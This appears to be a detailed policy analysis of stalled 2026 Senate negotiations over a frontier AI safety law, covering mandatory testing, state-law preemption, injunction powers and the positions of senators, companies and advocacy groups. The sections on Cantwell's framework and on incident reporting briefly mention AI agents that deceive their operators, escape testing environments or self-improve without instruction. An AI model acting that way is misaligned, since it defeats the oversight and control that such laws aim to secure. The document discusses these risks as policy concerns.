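Cantwell wrote on X that "meaningful legislation" would require the most powerful models to be tested by scientists at the national laboratories, federal research centers, some of which design the country's nuclear weapons. The tests would assess whether a model could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help someone develop biological or nuclear weapons.

She was blunter on the Senate floor on September 15, when she urged colleagues to "stop with saying the industry can do what it wants". Roll Call reported that she opposed a light-touch approach and asked for strong federal standards, independent testing and "real safeguards".

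Her argument rests mainly on incentives. A company that has spent heavily on a model wants to sell it, and its employees know that when they run the safety tests. Scientists at a national laboratory do not lose money if a model fails, and some of them can use classified information to judge it. That summer's break-ins also supported her argument on cyberattacks.

The drawback is that the laboratories would need enough staff and computers to test every leading model, and a backlog might delay releases. Delays would matter a great deal to Cruz, who told the Senate on September 29 that AI development was an economic and ideological race with China.

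Cantwell had asked for less earlier in 2026, when she co-sponsored a bill by Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that directed a center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop voluntary testing standards. In March, when the AI & Tech Brief newsletter asked her about the White House's framework for a national AI law, she said it identified "key areas to address" and that she was committed to developing a federal standard, but she did not endorse the framework's provisions. By September she wanted compulsory tests. The summer's incidents probably contributed to this change, though she may also have thought she had a stronger bargaining position.

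### The four main points

Cantwell explained more of her position on October 7 in a framework described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

| | Cruz | Klobuchar | Cantwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks? | Biological and nuclear threats | "The greatest risks posed by AI models", with no list | September: cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons. October: also chemical and radiological threats, loss of human control, automated self-improvement and AI agents that escape their testing environments |
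| Is testing compulsory? | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Who does the testing? | Not stated | Developers together with government experts | September: national laboratories. October: government and independent experts |
| Can release be delayed? | Not stated, but he wanted a role for judges | Not stated | September: not stated. October: yes, until an independent audit confirms that the model meets federal standards |

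The blanks in Cruz's column do not mean he opposed compulsory tests. He was describing the bill in a short social media post, and a few weeks later he was explaining why he disliked someone else's bill. Reuters' sources said the draft he was working on might let the commerce secretary send auditors to test products, so he was at least willing to discuss some form of government testing.

Neither Cruz nor Klobuchar criticized the other's position in these statements. Klobuchar's wording on scope was broader, but she may have meant the same two threats.

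The senators more likely disagreed about how much power the Commerce Department should have. On September 11, Rozen described that question as unsettled, and it was one of Cruz's objections to Warner's bill. But this does not show that Klobuchar was asking for more power, because Thune, Cantwell or the companies could also have been seeking changes to that provision.

The disagreements Gold reported on September 11 do not establish how far apart Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were on federal oversight either, because the senator named at the start of that story was Cantwell.

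Klobuchar did not tell Reuters whether developers would have to finish the tests before releasing a model, or what should happen if a model failed. Cruz did not say whether his judges would approve a block in advance or only hear an appeal. Those details would have affected how strict the law was more than the list of risks would.

### What Cantwell could do from outside

In March, the AI & Tech Brief newsletter predicted that Cantwell's office would lead for Senate Democrats if serious talks on a national AI law began. Cantwell had been the lead Democratic negotiator in 2025, when Republicans twice tried to override state AI laws. By September, Klobuchar had that role in the talks on catastrophic risk. None of the senators explained the change, but it may have been because Klobuchar had already written an AI bill with Thune.

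Cantwell still had influence on the committee. If she had persuaded every Democrat except Klobuchar to boycott a markup, as Democrats had done over other business in March, Cruz would have needed at least 14 of the committee's 15 Republicans to attend. Nobody has reported that Cantwell threatened to boycott an AI markup, and she had just worked with Cruz on the college sports bill.

A more ordinary danger for Cruz was that she would come and vote no. If the other Democrats followed her, the committee would approve the bill 16 to 12, with Klobuchar as the only Democrat in favor. The vote would be technically bipartisan, but Democrats outside the committee, most of whom had no part in writing the bill, would see that the colleagues who had studied it most closely thought it was too weak.

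Those other Democrats mattered because the bill needed 60 votes on the floor. If every Republican had backed it, Klobuchar would have needed only six other Democrats, and Cantwell could not have stopped her. But Republicans were unlikely to be unanimous. If ten had defected, Klobuchar would have needed 16 other Democrats, and she would probably have struggled to find them if Cantwell, the ranking member, was telling people that the bill let the industry do what it wanted.

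Cantwell therefore had no veto, but her opposition would have made every other problem with the bill harder to solve. The easiest way to avoid that was to give her some of what she wanted, such as mandatory tests or coverage of cyberattacks. Each concession risked losing Republicans, though not all of them. Hawley, for example, published an op-ed on September 29 calling for mandatory tests before release.

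Cantwell also had reason to wait. As Roll Call noted in October, she might return as committee chair if Democrats won the Senate in the midterms, and she would then control the markups.

### The AI Safety Board bill

While the three negotiators were stuck, other Democrats tried to pass a tougher bill without them. Warner and Brian Schatz introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 on September 24 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). Warner was vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee and did not sit on the Commerce Committee. Schatz and Andy Kim, who later spoke for the bill, were both on Commerce, so at least two of its Democrats publicly supported stricter rules than the talks had produced.

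Warner planned to ask for unanimous consent that afternoon but did not expect to get it. "Probably won't happen, but I'm going to keep pushing," he told reporters. The request that Cruz blocked came five days later, on September 29.

Developers would have had to put safety plans in place and give the new AI Safety Board access to each frontier model at least 45 days before release.

The 45 days went further than a bill Warner had introduced in July, which gave the National Security Agency 21 days to test a model and required developers to supply the model's weights and the software needed to run it. But *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, pointed out that a release did not depend on the agency finishing its tests. The bill also provided no way to resolve a disagreement over the results.

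The September bill may have had a similar weakness. Roll Call described a right of access and enforceable standards, but did not mention a requirement that the board approve a model before its release. If there was none, a board that found something alarming on the 44th day would have had to rely on its standards or persuasion to stop the release. A fixed waiting period is still useful because evaluators have time to find problems and the company knows the earliest date it can start selling.

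Schatz argued on the Senate floor that safety rules had to be mandatory. He said that companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" could not be expected to regulate themselves when doing so might cost their shareholders money. An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Kim cited safety incidents that AI companies had recently disclosed and said the bill could be part of a comprehensive approach.

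Cruz's objections covered the board's authority, the role of judges, state laws and the speed of the process. "Robust AI legislation needs to involve both sides," he said.

His complaint about haste was reasonable. The bill was five days old and did not yet have a number, and passing it by unanimous consent would have created a new federal regulator without a committee vote or a recorded floor vote. Warner and Schatz could fairly have replied that the bill would normally have gone through Cruz's committee, which had not held a markup on frontier models and was not going to hold one before the election.

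In the reasons Roll Call reported, Cruz did not attack compulsory testing or the 45-day period. The draft he was negotiating also gave powers to the commerce secretary, so he must have been willing to accept some authority for the department. He probably objected to how much authority Warner's bill gave it, and to the lack of a judge to check that authority. If so, he may have been closer to Klobuchar on testing than his public silence suggests.

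A single objection was enough to stop the bill, so the episode does not show how many senators would have voted for it. Warner said on October 1 that he would keep pushing for it, but he expected Congress to be away until after the November 3 election (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

### Cantwell's October framework

Cantwell published her framework on October 7, eight days after Semafor reported the standstill, so the framework could not have caused it. But it is the best evidence of what she would have asked for. It has six principles and no legislative text. An anonymous Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that it might become more than one bill and that the aim was bipartisan legislation.

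The main part deals with frontier models. NIST would write standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, with separate ones for open-source models, and update them as the technology changed. An independent auditor would have to confirm that a model met the standards before its developer could release it. The government and outside experts would test models continuously, including after they went on sale.

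This was a change from her September post, in which she had asked for tests at the national laboratories. The aide explained that national security experts might be best at testing whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while an outside group might know more about whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from a testing environment. This division seems sensible, since the laboratories' experience with weapons does not make them experts in deceptive software.

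Developers would also have to disclose risks publicly and report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction. The aide said that penalties could be civil or criminal but that the details would have to be settled in later discussions.

The audit requirement would need a transition period. If an auditor had to check each covered model against NIST's standards before release, a literal reading would bar all such releases until NIST had written the standards. Congress could solve this with interim standards or a starting date, but the choice would matter a lot to companies that release several models a year.

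The framework also covered children's use of AI, worker training, AI in consequential decisions, defenses against cyberattacks and international standards, which made it far broader than anything Cruz had described. Cantwell did find a Republican partner on cyber defense in Mike Rounds, Thune's fellow senator from South Dakota, who signed a letter with her, though that commits a senator to much less than co-sponsoring a bill. They wrote to two senior administration officials urging a comprehensive approach to AI safety and to AI-driven cyber threats, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

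The framework and the senators' draft differed most in what would happen if the government did nothing. Under the draft, as Reuters' sources described it, a company could apparently release its model unless the government stopped it. Under Cantwell's framework, the model would stay unreleased until an auditor had cleared it. A bill could combine Cantwell's audits of companies with the check Cruz wanted, a judge's review of the government, but the negotiators would first have had to decide who would bear the consequences of delay while experts were still arguing. Warner's 45-day wait was one possible compromise, since it would delay every company for a known period without necessarily requiring anyone's permission afterward.

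## Should the bill override state AI laws?

When Cruz blocked Warner's bill, he said that federal standards had to deal with the patchwork of state AI laws. Senate aides told Rozen that the draft Cruz was negotiating would have addressed that patchwork only for certain risks, such as AI help with nuclear or biological weapons.

Under a clause like that, states could still have regulated most of what people use AI for, including chatbots for children, deepfakes and hiring software. A ban on all state AI regulation would have blocked those rules too. The aides also spoke only of enforcement, so the state laws might have stayed on the books, and states could have enforced them if Congress repealed the federal clause.

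The draft offered a federal rule, the duty of care, in place of the state laws it would override. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that Congress has typically done this when it preempts state laws. The Supreme Court has also held that Congress cannot bar states from legislating in a field unless federal law regulates the private actors in it. Even so, by September 2026 AI preemption had a bad reputation in the Senate.

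### The moratorium of 2025

The reason was Cruz's proposal from the year before, which would have paused most state regulation of AI for ten years and put almost nothing in its place. Republicans attached it to a budget bill, which could pass with a simple majority but had to stick to budget matters, so Cruz tied the pause to federal grants for AI and broadband. Axios reported that this backfired. Opponents warned that states with AI laws could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband program as well as of the $500 million meant for AI.

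Many of the objections came from Republicans. A group of Republican governors wrote to Thune and Speaker Johnson asking them to remove the provision. In Cruz's home state, Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator, called it "federal overreach" and told The Texas Tribune that Texas would not be able to enforce new protections against AI-generated child pornography.

Marsha Blackburn was the loudest Republican critic of the moratorium on state AI laws in the Senate. On Sunday, June 29, 2025, she and Cruz agreed on a weaker version that would last five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. But according to Axios, new wording required states to prove that the exempted laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Advocacy groups called this a loophole and said Tennessee could lose its protections for children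 and artists. Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than 24 hours after making it, as Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. She told the Senate that states had passed laws on emerging technology and Congress had not.

Blackburn then joined Cantwell on an amendment to strip the moratorium from the bill. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 early on July 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium.

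The margin exaggerates how unpopular preemption was. If every Democrat backed the amendment, it needed four Republican votes, and Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) reported that at least four Republicans were on record against the moratorium the night before: Blackburn, Susan Collins, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul. Once the moratorium was going to lose, its supporters had little reason to vote to keep it, and even Cruz did not. Many Republicans probably still favored preemption.

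Not all the opponents wanted states to keep their powers forever. Blackburn said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act, and her 2026 package combined that act with preemption. Cantwell called the compromise "just another giveaway to tech companies", but after the vote she said senators could now work on a national framework.

Republicans tried again in November 2025, this time through the annual defense bill. Semafor attributed the revival to President Trump, who had complained about overregulation by the states. That attempt failed too. When Klobuchar negotiated with Cruz and Thune in 2026, her party had fought off preemption twice in the previous year.

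### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

A House Democrat had already tried accepting limits on state AI laws in exchange for a substantial federal rule. On June 4, 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, about a month before they introduced the FRONTIER Act. The draft would require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to hire licensed outside auditors. In return, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use or sell AI.

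The preemption was far narrower than the moratorium, but it still drew heavy opposition. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for regulation into a ceiling. The American Civil Liberties Union and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American labor unions, also opposed it. Mollenkamp reported in *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* that a commission of House Democrats refused to support the draft. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, favored preemption but said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee and its chairman, Brett Guthrie, rather than to Obernolte, for an AI bill.

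*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gave the most detailed criticism. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He objected to its definition of "development", which included training a model, adjusting it and deciding whether it was safe to release.

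Bullock expected courts to judge a state law by what it does in practice, whatever its wording. The Supreme Court did this when it struck down a California ban on selling certain pork, because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. A state child safety law might be written to apply to companies that offer chatbots, but if a company could obey it only by retraining the model, a court might decide by the same logic that the law regulated development.

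On this reading, the draft would almost certainly have overridden a Colorado law, a California law on disclosing training data, and parts of Texas's AI law, which forbids developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. Bullock worried even more about laws that states had not yet written, because the preemption would have lasted three years, during which AI was likely to become more dangerous.

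Bullock thought that replacing only the state laws on catastrophic risk would have been a "very reasonable compromise", and that most of the AI safety community would have supported it or stayed neutral. The clause that Reuters' sources described in September was closer to this than to the House draft.

### The state laws most at risk

Three states have laws aimed specifically at frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Each law requires developers to report serious incidents and the largest developers to also publish a safety framework.

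| Law | Status in November 2026 | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts in 2027 | 72 hours | $3 million for later violations |

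The deadlines and fines come mostly from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and the starting dates from Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois also requires independent audits.

Only California's law was in force while the senators were negotiating. New York's governor had signed the final RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but companies did not yet have to comply with it. New York kept preparing after the talks stalled, so the longer Congress waited, the more state work an override would undo. The state opened registration for developers on November 10, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

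### One duty under two clauses

From January 2027, New York will require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours. What they must report depends on the law's definitions, which Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes. The definitions cover several kinds of catastrophe, including expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack by a model with no meaningful human oversight, and a model that escapes its developer's control. To count as a catastrophe, a single incident must cause more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers must also report the theft of a model's weights if someone dies or is hurt as a result.

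Suppose first that Congress passes a narrow clause covering only biological and nuclear weapons. New York could then no longer punish a developer for failing to report that its model helped someone release a pathogen that injured a hundred people. But the state's 72-hour reporting deadline would still apply if a model shut down a power grid on its own and caused $2 billion in damage.

Some cases would be hard to classify. If someone steals a model's weights and people are hurt, the developer may not know within 72 hours whether a biological weapon was involved, and so whether New York's deadline applies. A sensible company would report anyway, but one that wanted to keep quiet could use the uncertainty as an excuse.

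A narrow clause could also leave a gap in incident reporting. Neither of Rozen's stories mentioned a federal duty to report incidents. If the senators' draft had none, public authorities would have lost a guaranteed early warning about the disasters the bill was meant to prevent. The commerce secretary could have asked a company for information, but would first have needed to know that something had happened.

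If Congress passed a broad clause like the one in the House draft, the state reporting duty would probably end for all kinds of incidents. A document from Trahan's office said that the New York, California and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized". New York or a company might dispute this, since an accident after a model's release is not obviously a matter of development. In place of the state rule, developers would report to a federal center within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

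New Yorkers would lose in some ways and gain in others. The federal deadline would be longer for most incidents but shorter for the most urgent ones. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the House draft also counted incidents that caused no actual harm, so it would have included some near misses that the state laws don't cover. But it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

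A ban like the 2025 moratorium would have been simpler and worse for New York: no state report, and no federal one.

Congress and New York could also avoid the conflict without preemption. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the New York office in charge of the RAISE Act can accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting. If Congress wrote a good reporting rule, New York could let companies follow it instead of the state's.

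### One national rule, or more than one?

Supporters of preemption point out that a frontier model is the same product everywhere. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that a farmer can build different pens to satisfy Californians, but training a second frontier model for one state would be a billion-dollar undertaking. The strictest state could therefore set the rules for the whole country, including for people who cannot vote there. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, concludes that a federal AI law must preempt state laws because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing.

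The argument for overriding state laws is strong when a law dictates how to train a model, but weaker for the three laws that exist, which mostly require companies to write documents and report accidents. Their main requirements are so similar that a company could meet the strictest deadline in all three states at little extra cost. The worry about a patchwork of state laws was mostly about future ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the more demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law.

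A better argument for a national rule is that the federal government can do things the states cannot. Bullock doubted that Illinois had the capacity to run a serious audit system for technology companies based elsewhere, and noted that xAI had satisfied California's law with a bare-bones safety document. A federal department with the power to set minimum standards could demand more. But this is a reason to pass a strong federal law, which could operate alongside the state laws.

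The main argument against preemption is that the federal rule might be weaker than the state laws it replaced. If the commerce secretary chose not to ask questions, a duty to take "reasonable steps" could protect the public less than a state law with a 72-hour deadline backed by a fine. Congress might also be slow to fix a weak rule. States have passed three frontier laws since 2025, while Congress has passed none.

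Cantwell was therefore open to a national rule if it was strong. She told the AI & Tech Brief newsletter in March that the country needed a federal standard that gave people "genuine assurance that AI is safe to use", and her October framework called for enforceable standards backed by audits. She did not say in either statement that she would give up state laws in return, and her record as the Democrats' lead negotiator against preemption suggests that she would have demanded a lot in exchange.

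### Did preemption stop the talks?

No source says the September talks broke down over preemption. On September 11, Gold described the dispute as being over how far the legislation should go, which could include state laws but more naturally refers to the duties on companies. Stan wrote three days later that the fight was over who would run the safety tests. Cruz told Everett and Gold only that there was no bipartisan agreement. In October, Punchbowl News blamed disagreements with Anthropic, according to Newsquawk's summary.

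The closest thing to evidence that preemption stalled the talks is Cruz's complaint about the patchwork of state laws, but he was criticizing Warner's bill, and his own draft reportedly already had a preemption clause. Klobuchar had kept negotiating over a text with such a clause, so she was at least willing to discuss it.

Negotiators were therefore known to disagree about preemption, but there is no proof that this stalled the talks. It may still have made the other disputes harder to settle. A Democrat asked to give up state laws had a reason to insist on compulsory tests and a strong Commerce Department, the parts of the bill that Cruz and the companies were most likely to resist.

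## What did AI companies and advocacy groups ask for?

AI companies and advocacy groups were sending Senate staff comments on the unreleased draft by early September. Hardly any of those comments have become public. The main exception comes from a Punchbowl News report about Anthropic, the only account that attributes the delay to a company.

### The reported dispute with Anthropic

Punchbowl's unnamed sources said the three senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. According to Newsquawk's summary, the company wanted the bill to require public disclosure of the risks of its systems and objected to the Commerce Department's "ongoing injunction power".

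Newsquawk's summary dates from about October 22, more than three weeks after Cruz and Klobuchar acknowledged the standstill. The headlines around it cover third-quarter results and a list of companies due to report earnings on October 23. Search engines incorrectly list the summary under July 30, which would make the dispute an early breakdown that the senators had got past by September.

It is less clear when the senators were "close". Punchbowl's sources could have meant mid-September, when Semafor's sources expected a bill within days. If they did, the dispute may explain the standstill. But Punchbowl's sources could also have meant a second attempt in October, after the talks had already stalled once.

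On September 29, Cruz blamed the lack of bipartisan agreement. He did not mention a company in the remarks Everett and Gold quoted. That explanation and the one blaming Anthropic could both be true. Senators do not need a company's permission to introduce a bill, so Anthropic's objections could stop one only if at least one of the three senators shared them or wanted the company's endorsement. Cruz had his own worries about the Commerce Department's power and may have welcomed the company's objection to it, and Klobuchar may have wanted the support of the company best known for backing AI regulation, though neither has said so.

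The sources' motives are also unknown. Blaming a company would have suited all three senators because it would have spared them from blaming each other. Anthropic was easy to blame that week because safety advocates had been attacking its leaked draft bill since October 16.

### Public disclosure or private reporting

In the draft that Reuters' sources described, the commerce secretary could ask a company to prove that it was taking reasonable steps. This is private reporting, in which an official sees the evidence and decides whether to share it. A public disclosure rule would also require the company to publish information such as which dangerous abilities it tested for, what it found and how it responded.

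The best argument for publication is that it does not depend on the secretary. If an administration lost interest in AI safety or was friendly with a particular company, outside researchers could still notice a missing test. Publication would also have helped judges interpret "reasonable", the draft's vaguest word, because they could compare a company's precautions with those its competitors had published. A company that skipped an important test would find it harder to call that normal.

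Preemption made the point more important, because if Congress stopped states from enforcing their publication rules on weapons risks and replaced them only with private reports to the secretary, the public would know less than before. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, made a related argument in October, saying that common federal standards made sense for public disclosure of testing and for incident reporting. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduced his statement.

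There are real objections to publication. A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help someone trying to make one, but if companies leave out the dangerous parts, outsiders may have little to check. Companies that must publish bad results also have a reason not to look hard for them. A law could address much of this by requiring a full report to the government and an edited one for the public, so it is a little surprising that this point could hold up a bill. Newsquawk's summary did not identify anyone who opposed disclosure.

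Anthropic had held this position since at least June 2025, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Congress to write transparency rules instead of freezing state regulation for ten years, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Three months later Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's SB 53 but said it would prefer federal rules. A federal disclosure rule would probably have required little extra of the company, since California already required it to publish a framework.

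### A single decision or a continuing power

The harder dispute was over the government's power to block a model. Rozen's September account described a government decision that a company could challenge in federal court. If the government decides only once, it examines a model before release and either blocks or allows it. The company can sue if the model is blocked. If the model is allowed, the company can sell it without expecting the government to intervene again.

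A continuing power would let the government stay involved after a model's release. Suppose the Commerce Department raises no objection to a model in January, and in March users discover that it can plan attacks on water systems when connected to certain software. The department could then seek or impose a block, even if thousands of businesses were already using the model. It might also keep an existing order in force while the company tried to show that a repaired version was safe.

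Anthropic probably objected to an order that had no end date, or to letting the Commerce Department block a model without a judge. The company's own draft bill would have let the government block a model's "release or use", so Anthropic had apparently accepted that a block could come after release. But the draft would have required the department to go to court each time, and it limited court orders to 45 days.

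Supporters of a continuing power can point out that nobody knows everything a model can do when it is released. Users find ways around filters, and developers add tools and updates that change the model's abilities. If the government had only one chance to object, it would also have a reason to object whenever it was unsure, which could delay more releases than a power to act later would.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, went further, saying that the government should be able to block a model first and argue about it in court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. He thought the government had already blocked Anthropic's model Fable 5 informally, doing lasting damage to relations with American allies, and that a formal power that companies could quickly challenge would be better.

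The best argument on Anthropic's side is that a department able to stop a company's main product at any time could abuse that power without formally using it. An official could hint at a block during an unrelated dispute, and the company might give in before any judge heard about it. Anthropic had particular reason to worry because it had gone to court over the administration's efforts to blacklist it. Cimino called the power to halt a model "substantial" and said that courts should apply "a meaningful standard".

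He also said that the bar could not be so high that the government never used the power. He cited how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers as a model for emergencies. Mowshowitz replied that this comparison helped the other side. Under American workplace safety law, the labor secretary can ask a judge to stop an imminent danger and can get a temporary order before the employer is notified.

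That exchange suggests a possible compromise. A judge could grant a short emergency block within hours, and the department would then have to justify a longer one at a full hearing. The department could return with new evidence after the release, but it would need a judge's approval each time. This would address much of what concerns Anthropic and Cruz while still letting the government act quickly. There is no reporting on whether the negotiators considered it.

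### What Anthropic was asking for elsewhere

In June 2026, Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). A spokesperson later told Politico that the leaked draft represented proposals the company had been promoting since June, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Cimino said Anthropic had shared the text with a few congressional offices working on the issue. The three negotiators may have had it, but this is unproven because he did not name the offices.

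The draft was weaker than one would expect from those statements. Evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department about any imminent danger within 72 hours, but the companies they evaluated could pay them. Hashim noted that the evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves. Bullock, of LawAI, expected them to compete by offering the easiest audit at the lowest price. Hashim still preferred some parts of the draft to the House's FRONTIER Act, including the rules on company security and on models that escape containment.

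The draft would also have stopped other officials from suspending a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hashim reported that the ban extended to state legislatures and courts acting on catastrophic-risk grounds. Calvin, of Encode, concluded that the bill would probably make it even harder to get a court order against a frontier model. Cimino disputed part of this, saying the government would keep its other national security powers, but promised to revise the preemption wording.

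Anthropic does not seem to have answered the Punchbowl report directly. The closest it came was in early December, when Amodei replied to a critic on X. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026), a Chinese news report, reproduced the post in translation. Amodei said that the company should not have presented its text as if it were a complete bill and that the preemption clause was too broad. He promised to support mandatory tests and audits, employee-like access for evaluators, and a system that could hold back models on safety grounds. He also wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed.

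Those commitments are considerably stronger than the October draft, but they do not settle the dispute over injunctions, because Amodei's list leaves open who would order a block and how long it could last. They also came more than two months after the standstill, so they are weak evidence of what the company was telling senators in September.

### OpenAI wanted a bill soon

OpenAI's main public request was that Congress act quickly. In his September 9 post, Chris Lehane wrote that lawmakers should have "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". According to Gold, Lehane said that several serious proposals on frontier safety were circulating and that Congress should act before it adjourned. In the passages Gold quoted, he did not endorse any particular proposal, including the Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz draft.

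OpenAI had been more specific in June. Altman toured Capitol Hill with a plan that included mandatory review of models, and met leaders of both parties. Semafor reported that OpenAI had also adopted what it called "reverse federalism", meaning that Congress would build on existing state laws. Republicans had earlier tried to override those laws. A person familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor that companies were growing impatient because states were moving ahead of Congress.

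OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to want a federal law quickly, though this does not make its safety concerns insincere. Its record on liability was less encouraging for supporters of a strong duty of care. In April it backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded frontier developers from liability for some catastrophes, including 100 or more deaths and harm from biological or nuclear weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic opposed the bill. Nobody has reported what OpenAI thought of the duty of care in the senators' draft.

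Industry pressure could also backfire. Semafor noted in June that Hawley and other Republican critics of big technology companies were reluctant to give AI firms anything that looked like a win. An endorsement from Altman might have reassured some senators but made others suspicious.

### Slowing down without breaking antitrust law

By mid-September, several leaders of the largest AI companies were calling for slower development. That went much further than the senators' draft, which reportedly would have let the government block an unsafe model but would not have set a pace for the industry.

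Anthropic had not turned the idea into a legislative proposal. Cimino said in October that the proposals in Amodei's essay on pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy. Senators who read the headlines in September may not have known what the companies wanted them to pass.

A voluntary slowdown could also raise antitrust problems. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its competitors, so each would want the others to promise to slow down too. But antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, and a joint promise to delay new models could look like such an agreement even if the companies had good motives.

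Congress could remove that obstacle with an antitrust exemption. Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow one for AI companies in the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. Gold (2026) reported on September 17, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that the effort had gained new significance with the debate over AI safety. Her account describes it as an attempt, which suggests that the exemption did not last.

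An exemption would let companies cooperate on safety without waiting for a regulator, but it would not make any of them slow down. It would also let the few companies with the best models make agreements that might keep out smaller competitors. A binding federal limit avoids both problems because it applies to every company, so they do not have to bargain with each other. Such a limit is much harder to write than an exemption, and nothing suggests that the three senators were trying to write one.

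### What advocacy groups wanted

Safety groups made their clearest public demand during the talks in a September 16 letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies. The groups wanted mandatory audits, which would have been stricter than the draft, which reportedly let the secretary decide whether to send auditors.

Other advocates, including Bullock and Calvin, explained their views mostly by criticizing Anthropic's draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, argued that if Congress overrode many state safety laws, it should at least create federal rules that could "evolve in time". These complaints could also apply to the senators' bill, depending on its wording, but they aren't evidence of what the bill said.

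Some politicians on the left wanted much more. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency. Cruz seems unlikely to accept those proposals.

Even less is on record about what consumer groups wanted from this bill. The labor and civil liberties organizations that opposed the House draft in June objected to its limits on state laws, and they would probably have looked first at the same clause in the Senate version. The bill covered only catastrophic risks and offered little to people worried about chatbots, scams or their jobs, so these groups had less reason than the safety groups to help it pass.

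## Would President Trump and Republican leaders have let the bill pass?

Even with support from every company and advocacy group, the bill would have needed President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In mid-September, he made a signature look unlikely.

### What Trump said

On September 13, during a trip to Ireland, Trump blamed the new safety warnings on "a lot of negative forces" and said, "Whoever wins AI wins" (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*).

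Trump went much further the next day in a series of Truth Social posts. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Roll Call reported that he added, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!"

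Trump's claim about existing powers matters most for the senators' bill, because it could be true even if the danger is real. His example was Anthropic, which he said his administration had stopped "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. The government had temporarily banned one of its more advanced models, and the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk. So the government could put pressure on a developer without a new law. But the March injunction in Anthropic's favor suggests that the legal basis for using existing powers was weaker than Trump implied. The senators' draft would have given his commerce secretary clearer legal authority.

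Trump also asked why business leaders would seek rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Some of his allies in Silicon Valley suspected that the leading labs wanted regulations to protect their position. These views conflict, but either was a reason to oppose a bill.

### Did he mean this bill?

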